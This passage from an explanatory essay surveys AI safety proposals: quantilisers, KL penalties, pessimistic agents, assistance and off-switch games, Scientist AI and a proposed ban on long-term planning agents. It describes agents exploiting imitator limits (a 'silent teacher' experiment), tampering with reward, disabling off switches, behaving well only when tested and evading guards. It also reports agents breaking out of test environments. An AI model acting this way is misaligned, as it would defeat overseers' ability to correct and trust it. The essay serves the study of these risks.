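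A quantiliser's base distribution can also go out of date. One objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that the easiest way to get it might be to build a maximiser and let it do the work. MIRI answered that a quantiliser would avoid this if building a maximiser was very unlikely under the base distribution. That was reasonable in 2015, but people now hand work to AI agents every day. Delegation would no longer be unlikely under a distribution based on what people do, so MIRI's answer holds only if the agents they use are safe.

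Stronger protection means weaker performance. Choosing from the top 1% is roughly like taking the best of 100 attempts by a person. To find a plan that a person would think of once in a million attempts, a developer would have to set q to about a millionth, and the theorem would then allow a million times the usual harm. The developer only has to change one number, and may see better results at once without seeing the extra risk. More generally, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limits on the amount of optimisation will significantly reduce performance, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where there is no danger. It doesn't expect the benefits to justify this loss.

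### Penalties for departing from human behaviour

Developers of language models already use something similar to a quantiliser. During reinforcement learning, they commonly penalise the model for departing from a base policy, usually the same network when it had only been trained to predict text. People wrote most of that text, so the base policy roughly imitates them. This limit is also aimed at the second assumption, because the agent forgoes high-reward actions that a person would be unlikely to take.

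The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a)/β(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the trained model takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the base policy does. If the model always takes an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also departs from its base distribution by 4.6 nats, but it offers much more protection than a KL limit of the same size. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, the quantiliser takes it with a probability of at most 0.01%. A model under the KL limit could take that action about 38% of the time and otherwise behave normally, because the limit applies only to an average.

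A KL penalty is still useful because it is infinite for anything the base policy never does. If the base policy were a trustworthy person, the penalty would completely rule out anything that person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this protection can disappear when the base policy only imitates that person. An imitator that can't predict what the person would do in a new situation has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, a model that takes the action 1% of the time incurs no penalty for it.

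Their main theorem shows how an advanced agent could exploit this. Their imitator is idealised. It considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour and, like AIXI, gives shorter programs more weight. The argument then has four steps:

1. Take any event that has never happened before and is simple to describe.
2. One of the imitator's hypotheses is that the person behaves normally until this event and afterwards does whatever brings nearly the most reward. Its program is longer than the one for normal behaviour by only a limited number of bits, most of which describe the event, the reward and a planning method.
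3. The imitator's data can't count against this hypothesis, because it makes the same predictions as normal behaviour until the event happens.
4. The agent waits for the event and then acts as the hypothesis predicts. The total penalty, over the rest of its life, is no more than the number of extra bits.

If the extra part of the program takes 1,000 bits and the agent then performs a billion actions, the penalty is at most a millionth of a bit per action. So a limit that looks strict for each word a model writes could be far too loose over its lifetime. The theorem holds even if the person would never behave this way.

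More data barely helps. It makes simple new events rarer, so the agent has to wait for a more complex one, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

They also tested part of the argument on a language model. The open-weight model Mixtral played a student, and an agent based on the same model learned to play the teacher. The agent's reward was an automated score of how positive the student's replies were. The researchers gave the agent a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of a fixed penalty.

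With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent also changed its line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the same budget, silence was at least as common.

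Ten nats of divergence from the base policy is enough for an agent to do consistently what the base policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 meets a student's remarks with repeated silence. This behaviour required less divergence from the imitator than it would have from real teachers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of conversations, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

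A silent teacher is much less serious than a takeover, and the researchers say that both the imitator and the agent were too weak to show the full effect. They confirmed that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, unhuman habit for a small one-off penalty, but not that plans for getting the most reward are simple in the same way, which is the part of the theory that matters most for catastrophe. Still, the result undermines much of Cohen's earlier exemption for agents tied to human imitation, which now covers only agents under a very tight limit or tied to a different kind of imitator.

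A tight limit is hard to keep. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each word or part of a word, which they describe as the usual practice. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, it ignored the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. A developer whose model isn't improving would naturally loosen the limit.

### An imitator that asks for help

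Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 35% | 5% | – |
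| Second model | 50% | 49% | 1% | – |
| Third model | 55% | 45% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 55% | 43% | 2% | – |
| Cautious imitator (lowest) | 50% | 35% | 0% | 15% |

An agent tied to the ordinary imitator could always choose C for a KL penalty of 3.9 nats, but one tied to the cautious imitator could never choose it because the penalty would be infinite. As long as the set includes a correct model of the person, a KL limit based on the cautious imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person.

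The agent has to stop and ask when its models disagree, though it does so less and less as it learns. The bigger difficulty is that the imitator is also an idealised algorithm, and in 2024 its designers didn't know how to approximate it in practice. Several neural networks could stand in for the plausible models, but the designers were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe was possible, since all the networks might overlook the same thing. They describe the likely result as "decently-superhuman performance", which is less than a developer could hope for from an unrestricted agent. Developers would be tempted to go back to the ordinary imitator, which already exists and never stops to ask.

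### Planning for the worst plausible world

The same caution can apply to an agent's world model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps just enough of its most probable world models to account for more than a set fraction of its belief. It judges each policy by how well it does in whichever of these models is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy that does best. The agent lets a mentor, who may be a person, choose instead if the mentor seems likely to do considerably better or if every option could lead to no reward at all.

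Suppose the agent has two options and three plausible world models. Carrying on as usual earns 0.5 in all three. Putting paper in front of the camera earns 1 in two of them and 0 in the third, where it ends all reward forever. If the models are equally probable, the paper has the higher expected reward, 0.67 against 0.5. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 0 with the paper and 0.5 without it, and leaves the camera alone. This makes the second assumption false, because the agent turns down an experiment that would be worthwhile on average.

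The safety theorem depends on there always being a model like the third one. For any event that the agent could recognise with its available computing power, it has a world model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing can refute this doomed model beforehand. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep it in the set, causing the event is never better than the alternatives in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that

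chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/w

where w is the doomed model's starting weight. If w is 0.1%, setting β to 99.999% limits the chance to 1%, but setting it to 99% gives no guarantee. A realistic world model is so complicated that its starting weight would be minute, and β would have to be correspondingly close to 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which only the mentor acts could raise the weight first.

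If a mentor would never cause a certain catastrophe, a pessimistic enough agent probably won't either, even if its designers never described or even thought of that catastrophe. For an idealised agent, this contradicts the no-remedy claim more directly than the other designs here do, because the guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't depend on a locked room. The guarantee requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and it allows a small chance of failure.

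In the long run, the pessimistic agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the action "heads" gives a reward of 1, "tails" gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But nobody knows how long this learning would take in general, and the full algorithm takes too much computation to run, except with a very simple set of world models. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

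The theorem covers only things that have never happened before. Once the mentor has done something, even by accident, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do it. If the mentor once covered the camera to clean it, the guarantee might no longer apply to covering the camera, though it might still apply to covering it with a picture of a higher number.

The theorem also applies to good and bad events alike. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unprecedented catastrophe may leave unprecedented good events, such as the first cure for a disease, to its mentor too. A developer who wanted discoveries would therefore be tempted to lower β, which would weaken the protection against all unprecedented events, including catastrophes.

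## Agents unsure of their goal, and predictors without one

Quantilisers and pessimistic agents still pursue reward, though within limits. Other designs give the system something else to pursue, or nothing at all.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary reward maximiser can raise its total by installing a more generous reward function, because each reward depends on the function in force when it arrives. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. He proposed that such a program should judge every imagined future by the reward function it has at the moment of choosing. Everitt and colleagues write the difference as

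ordinary agent: maximise Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

present-function agent: maximise Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, θₜ is the reward function in force at that step, and θₖ is the function in force at step k, when the agent chooses.

They explain the effect with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly influences. An agent can have a reason to change something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. For the ordinary agent, one such path runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function and on to tomorrow's reward. Judging tomorrow by today's function removes the arrow from tomorrow's function to the reward. The agent can't change today's function either, because it was set before the agent acted.

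Tomorrow's reward function still affects today's score indirectly, because it affects what the agent does tomorrow, and today's function scores the resulting state of the world. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its reward function, even from people who want to correct it. An agent can instead plan as if it will always choose by today's function, whatever happens to that function later. It then ignores the indirect effect too, so it neither seeks nor resists changes to the function.

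Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding, then collects both |
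| Present-function agent that plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Present-function agent that ignores later changes | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |

The result for the last agent assumes that its reward function affects the world only through its actions. If outsiders could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them it would cooperate.

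### Protecting what the function sees

An agent with no reason to rewrite its reward function may still feed it false information. In a second grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the unaltered function counts them as real. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to its camera image. An agent that knows it taped up the pictures doesn't believe it has found any diamonds.

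Cohen rejects this remedy in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He expects a present-function agent to create other agents, which would gain power and make sure the original agent received the observations its function scores highest. He argues that basing reward on beliefs would prevent this only in a known environment, which would require designers to write a perfect world model by hand. He also thinks that rewriting the function is a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a world model. Such an agent already has its reward function and doesn't need to model it, so it never considers plans to change the function.

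Cohen overstates what the remedy needs. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its world model, as long as the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. This is still demanding, because somebody has to find the part of the learned model that represents diamonds and not confuse it with the part that predicts what the camera will show. If they choose the wrong part, the agent has a reason to tape up pictures again. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably for an agent that works in the wider world, so Cohen's practical conclusion stands.

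### Giving the machine an uncertain goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to giving a machine any fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already expressed this idea as a game between a person and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's reward function, but the robot doesn't know that function.

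An ordinary reward maximiser tries to maximise the signal from its designers, whereas a robot in an assistance game treats a signal only as evidence about what the person wants. If the robot forges a note from its owner saying "well done", the owner is no better off, so the robot has gained nothing by its own measure.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell used a small assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. The person knows what the plan is worth and, if the robot waits, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to both of them.

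Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch in the person's hands. In general, it gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the plan and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is zero if the robot is already sure whether the plan is good or bad.

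The last column of the table shows what happens if the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a faultless person | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

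A robot that is certain gains nothing from the off switch, so even the slightest chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. With these payoffs, a robot that favours the plan waits only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Even a fully rational person will make mistakes if they can't see everything the robot sees, so the robot also defers less when it has better information.

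Uncertainty makes a machine defer to a person only if the person can reduce that uncertainty. Russell points out that a machine with no prospect of learning more can replace its uncertain objective with the average. The robot with 60% confidence would then treat the plan as worth 2 and carry it out.

The agent in Saklakov's model resisted shutdown because it would lose all its later reward. The robot in the off-switch game is an improvement because it loses only what the person would also lose. But its designers want it to learn, and as it learns, it grows more confident and has less reason to defer. This is harmless if its confidence is justified. However, if its starting beliefs rule out what the person really wants, it may become 99% sure that a plan worth −10 is good and override the person when the switch is most needed.

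### Whether human behaviour is a safer signal than reward

Cohen argues that behaviour, as evidence of a goal, has the same weakness as reward. A robot sees only a record of somebody's choices, such as key-presses, so it can form a version of the camera hypothesis in which its goal is whatever the recorded key-presses imply, no matter who makes them. It could then take over the keyboard and enter choices that imply a very easy goal. In his essay, Cohen also considers richer kinds of information, such as people's comparisons between actions or their ratings of imagined histories. He concludes that the kind of information is not the central issue as long as the agent has to learn how the world works.

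The analysis by Everitt and colleagues offers a reply. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the person's actual preferences, which the diagram places beyond the robot's influence. The records of the person's choices affect the payoff only by informing the robot's later decisions. The robot's only reason to interfere with those records is therefore to make them more informative, and it learns nothing about the person from key-presses it makes itself. *AssistanceZero* (2025) similarly argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback.

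This reply is sound if the robot has a correct account of how preferences lead to behaviour. It can't learn that account from experience, because it never observes the preferences, so the designers have to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested assuming that people choose what serves their goals, with some random error. As Everitt and colleagues note, that assumption doesn't describe data the robot has tampered with, so the robot might treat forged key-presses as real evidence. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can describe the link between human preferences and behaviour well enough, including in situations the robot has created.

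Even with a correct description, the robot could seek information in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues mention forcibly interrogating the user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what a person sees if the person is not perfectly rational. The diagram also assumes that preferences stay fixed. Russell thinks it is still unclear how to stop AI systems from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He thinks the algorithms that select social media posts already make their users more predictable.

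Everitt has described another design that doesn't need a hand-written account of human behaviour. The agent works out what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then pursues that function. Nothing it does now can change what would have happened under the harmless policy, so it gains nothing by tampering. Cohen's essay dismisses most safety proposals, but he considers this the most likely of three related designs to work, leaving aside the computation it would need. The design is inflexible, however. Once the agent starts doing useful work, it permanently loses the chance to learn some things about its goal. It may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made if it had followed the harmless policy.

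### Mistaking means for ends

People's choices can mislead a machine without any tampering. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

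They prove that confusing means with ends can be disastrous in a world with only three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1 and an end with a large reward. Suppose the end is worth 100, and after reaching it the agent spends about 100 steps in the ordinary state before it can try again. An agent that repeatedly goes through the means to the end earns 99 in about 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose instead that the agent has learned a reward function that is correct except that it assigns 5 to the means, because people so often choose it. By that function, staying at the means forever earns 5 per step, while continuing to the end earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays at the means and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

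A common method of learning rewards from human choices makes this mistake because it assumes that people choose only for immediate reward. A robot that accurately modelled how people plan would avoid it. But Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate means from ends perfectly, and their example shows that a small error can be enough to cause the failure. They expect similar failures in realistic environments where good outcomes are hard to repeat but the steps towards them are easy to repeat, though they have not proved this.

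### Making assistance games practical

Assistance games are hard to compute, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have and for how the person will respond. *AssistanceZero* extends the planning method behind AlphaZero with a network that predicts a person's actions and rewards. Its assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to build structures in the video game Minecraft. This is progress on computation, but much weaker evidence about the link between preferences and behaviour, because what people want when building a Minecraft house is far simpler than what they want from the world.

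### A system that explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposes building a system with no goal. They cite the 2022 argument as one reason for avoiding agents. Their alternative, Scientist AI, combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

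Suppose somebody asks whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. One theory, which has a 70% probability of being true, implies a 1% risk, and another, which has a 30% probability, implies a 50% risk. The inference machine should answer 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 16%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%. Including the less likely theory is meant to prevent such overconfidence.

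Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists with research, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping people build more intelligent systems safely. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop it, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

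Even before any reinforcement learning, an ordinary language model is not a safe substitute. People deceive each other and try to stay alive, and a model that learns from their text may imitate these tendencies. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore change both the data and the training.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a system called the Predictor, whose data is sorted into facts and claims before training begins. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said something. For example, a company's statement that its product is safe is evidence that the company made the statement, but not proof that the product is safe. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Users can then ask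 about the world instead of asking what a person would say about it.

The training must also ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers. If developers rewarded the Predictor for forecasts that turned out to be accurate after release, they would also be rewarding it for influencing events to make its forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make sure it does. Developers must therefore score the Predictor only on a fixed dataset, and they can't choose between saved versions by how well their forecasts did in use. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, but training never favours one effect over another.

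### How likely a dangerous predictor is

Honest training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Cohen's essay mentions the worry that a very advanced predictor might answer accurately until a critical moment, then deliberately make a mistake in order to gain power. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem in 2026 limits the probability of a dangerous predictor:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

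If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar scores on the training data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a scheme works only if the predictor understates the danger in 30 separate answers, and a random predictor has an independent 50% chance of doing so in each. About one random predictor in a billion would do so in all 30. If training made such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most about one in a million.

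If the errors are not independent, the figure could be much worse. A single blind spot about one kind of weapon might cause all 30 errors. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for thinking that C and R are small, but don't measure either in a real system. The argument for a small C is more convincing, because training that never rewards consequences does not directly favour a schemer. It could still favour one by accident, if whatever makes a predictor dangerous also makes it easier for training to find.

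The theorem also doesn't protect against hazards that the data doesn't reveal, because it measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the dataset. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse too. The Predictor can explain its answers through statements whose probabilities it also estimates, which should make hidden reasoning harder to sustain, but Bengio and colleagues accept that it might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

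### A guard for other agents

Before the system releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and how likely the same harm would be if it gave no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The 30% risk is far above an acceptable limit, so the system gives no answer.

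The same check could apply to an agent's actions. The agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability of various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk is too high. Unlike a second reward maximiser, an honest predictor would have no reason to allow a dangerous action in return for a share of the reward.

In his essay, Cohen argues against a similar arrangement in which a person approves every action. He reasons that an agent capable of taking over would already have to avoid suspicion, so it would choose actions that looked harmless. He thinks that even automating the overseer perfectly wouldn't help. The guard in Scientist AI is meant to do better by predicting what an action will cause, whether or not the action looks suspicious. This works only if the guard's model of the world is good enough to predict what the agent is planning. That becomes harder as agents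 improve, and a guard built with technology a year older than the agent's might not recognise the first step of its plan.

### Progress in 2026

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his latest research had raised his optimism "by a big margin". The paper containing the theorem followed in July. It specifies what the sorting of facts and claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and test the core components at scale.

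According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The Logic describes its immediate aim as a guard that companies could attach to their existing models. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would also need independent verification and operational controls. These are sensible ways to use a predictor that may be wrong, but they fall far short of replacing agents.

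### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program could turn the Predictor into an agent. It would list possible actions, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve some goal, carry that action out and repeat. If the goal were to maximise the number arriving through a reward channel, an honest Predictor would report that seizing the channel brings the highest number, and its honesty would make that plan easier to find. The resulting agent could meet the conditions of the 2022 argument even though the Predictor itself has no goal.

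In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in April, Bengio argued that an extended version of the design can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The agent's goals would be written in code that people can inspect, and the Predictor would check its actions for harm. This would be an advantage over a network whose goals nobody can read. But the proof in the July paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and a developer could remove the check while keeping the rest. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls this a problem of governance, because no theorem about training can prove that nobody will build the extra program.

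A predictor is also harder to sell than an agent. A company that wants a program written or a customer's complaint resolved will usually pay more for a system that does the work than for one that estimates whether a proposed solution would succeed. Critics whom Wiblin cites add that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced models are so expensive to match and are improving so fast. A guard avoids some of this difficulty because companies can buy it and keep their agents. Partly for that reason, Bengio and colleagues recommended a guard in 2025 as a way to manage the risk if society builds agentic AGI anyway.

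## The proposal to ban capable long-term planning agents

A safe design does not protect people if a developer builds something more dangerous instead. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that governments should ban developers from building the most dangerous kind of system, sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen wrote the article with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield.

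The proposal relies on the conditional claim, since there would be little reason to ban a harmless agent. It also requires the building claim to be false, because a ban would be pointless if somebody was bound to build the agent anyway. It doesn't depend on the no-remedy claim, because even if a safe version is possible, a ban makes sense as long as nobody can tell it from a dangerous one.

### What the ban would cover

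The 2022 argument was that a reward maximiser has a reason to remove people who might withhold its reward. In the article, Cohen and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to any agent that plans towards a goal over a long horizon, whether or not the goal is reward. For example, an agent told to maximise a company's profits over ten years would do better if nobody could interrupt it. The case for the ban therefore doesn't depend on whether training produces models that seek reward.

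The proposed ban would cover a system only if it is a long-term planning agent and is sufficiently capable. A system that only predicts is not a long-term planning agent, however capable it is, and neither is an agent that considers only the next few rewards. An agent that plans far ahead but badly would not be covered either, because the concern is with agents that plan much more effectively than people.

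A regulator would have to judge a system's capability before the system existed, so the article proposes treating a system as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has seen it use them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that the article doesn't specify how much is enough. The only specific measure the article suggests is the computing power used in training.

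To enforce the ban, Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. Reporting would alert regulators to training runs they might not otherwise know about. Production controls would make it harder for developers to evade the ban by lying in their reports, because they would still need an enormous number of chips. The controls apply before training because an agent able to defeat its developers might do so during testing, so a ban that began at release could come too late.

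### Why tests can't clear such an agent

Regulators usually have dangerous products tested. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains why testing is difficult for these agents. Testers want to know whether the agent would escape human control if it could. If they leave the safeguards in place, a capable agent that notices them has a reason to behave well. If they remove the safeguards so that the agent can really escape, a failed test could cause a catastrophe.

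The agent may not need to recognise a test. Osogami mentions one agent that behaves harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time its developers will have released it, and another that waits until its supervisors aren't paying attention.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the agent's ability to spot tests. Suppose people begin by thinking there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous. A safe agent passes every test, and a dangerous one passes each test with probability s. If the agent passes n independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous is

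0.1sⁿ / (0.1sⁿ + 0.9)

| Share of tests that a dangerous agent would pass | Chance it is dangerous after 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

More testing helps a great deal if the agent sometimes reveals during tests that it is dangerous. It does not help if the agent acts dangerously only when it is certain nobody is testing it, which is the case in the last row.

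In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, which supports the worry that tests can be dangerous. That year's events give less support to the idea that agents can always spot a test, since the Claude models that attacked outside companies mistook real computers for a simulation. Tests of current models can therefore still reveal something, but the argument is about agents with much better judgement.

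The argument about good behaviour also applies mainly to agents that can delay seeking reward, since Mallen's honest tests should expose a model that seeks reward only in its current episode. Testers can also examine a model's internal activity, where Beigi and colleagues found signs that a model understood its grader before it cheated regularly. Nobody has shown that this would work on an agent that was trying to hide its plans, but the argument doesn't rule out this kind of evidence.

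The argument is therefore a strong one against licensing a capable long-term planner solely because it behaves well in tests, but it doesn't rule out licensing one on other evidence. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for its whole lifetime, so the ban as worded would cover a sufficiently capable version, even though a theorem limits the chance that it causes an unprecedented catastrophe. A sensible law would allow exemptions for designs whose safety is supported by better evidence than tests.

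### Whether the line fits language models

AIXI clearly fits the article's category, because its formula contains a goal and a horizon. A language model is harder to classify, because it may or may not have acquired a goal that extends beyond its training tasks.

Osogami describes two ways to make an agent from such a model. The model can choose the actions itself, or a separate program can break a task into parts, search through possible plans and use the model for individual steps. In the second case, the model and the program together form the long-term planner. A customer could assemble one from a model and a program that were each legal, much as a short program could turn Bengio's Predictor into an agent.

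A supporter of the ban can reply that assembling the agent also counts as building it. That rule is reasonable for a company that assembles agents openly, but harder to enforce against thousands of customers. Controls on resources would apply to the model itself, which is the expensive part to make. But almost any advanced model could become a component of a long-term planner, so controls strict enough to prevent this would restrict most advanced AI, including many systems to which the argument for the ban doesn't apply. A ban narrow enough to spare those systems would miss agents that people assemble later. This trade-off seems to be the most serious difficulty with the proposal.

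A regulator could still identify clear cases from facts that developers know. An agent trained to maximise a company's profits over a year is a long-term planner by design, while a chatbot scored on one answer at a time is not. Programming agents that work for days fall in between. The lack of a natural boundary doesn't rule out a ban, since laws often limit things that vary continuously, such as a car's speed. However, the length of the training tasks would be a poor guide to how far ahead a schemer plans, since its goal extends beyond those tasks.

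### Computing power or autonomous operation

Computing power is convenient because a regulator can estimate it before training begins. Osogami cites a rule of thumb for language models:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion values and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

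Osogami accepts that training compute has been a fairly good guide to what language models can do, since most share the same basic design. But he calls the compute thresholds arbitrary and argues that they miss agents that get much of their planning ability from computation after training. A model of modest size may plan very well if a program lets it explore thousands of possibilities before each action.

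He doesn't think limiting this later computation would work either. Several people can run the same agent at once without knowing about each other. If each run had a 1% chance of finding a disastrous loophole, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent runs would find one, even if no user did anything unusual. An agent can also store its results for another agent to use, which makes it unclear where one run ends. And if an agent keeps learning while it works, nobody can cleanly separate training from use.

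Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, regardless of how its developers built it. He reasons that developers can identify and remove harmful individual actions, and that a short sequence isn't very different from a single action. But nobody can guarantee the safety of thousands or millions of optimised actions. In its simplest form, his rule treats the risk of sequences of T actions as low enough to allow if experience has shown that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk.

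A limit on actions has advantages, because people can count actions much more easily than they can observe the state of the world, and the limit applies equally to an agent that somebody has assembled from legal parts. But an action is not a fixed unit. Starting a program is one action, and the program might then take a million more. The rule also relies on testing. The evidence that 999 actions are safe comes from watching agents take 999 actions, and an agent with a long-term goal could behave well throughout because it expected a longer limit later. Finally, the limit only governs how people use an agent, so somebody could still steal or misuse a dangerous one. It would work better alongside a ban on building such agents than in place of one.

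Part of the criticism of computing-power thresholds also doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal, which uses computing power only to judge capability. A predictor trained with 10²⁷ operations would remain legal because it isn't a planning agent. The danger of setting the threshold too high is more serious, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a system that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ a little over three years later.

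### What people would give up

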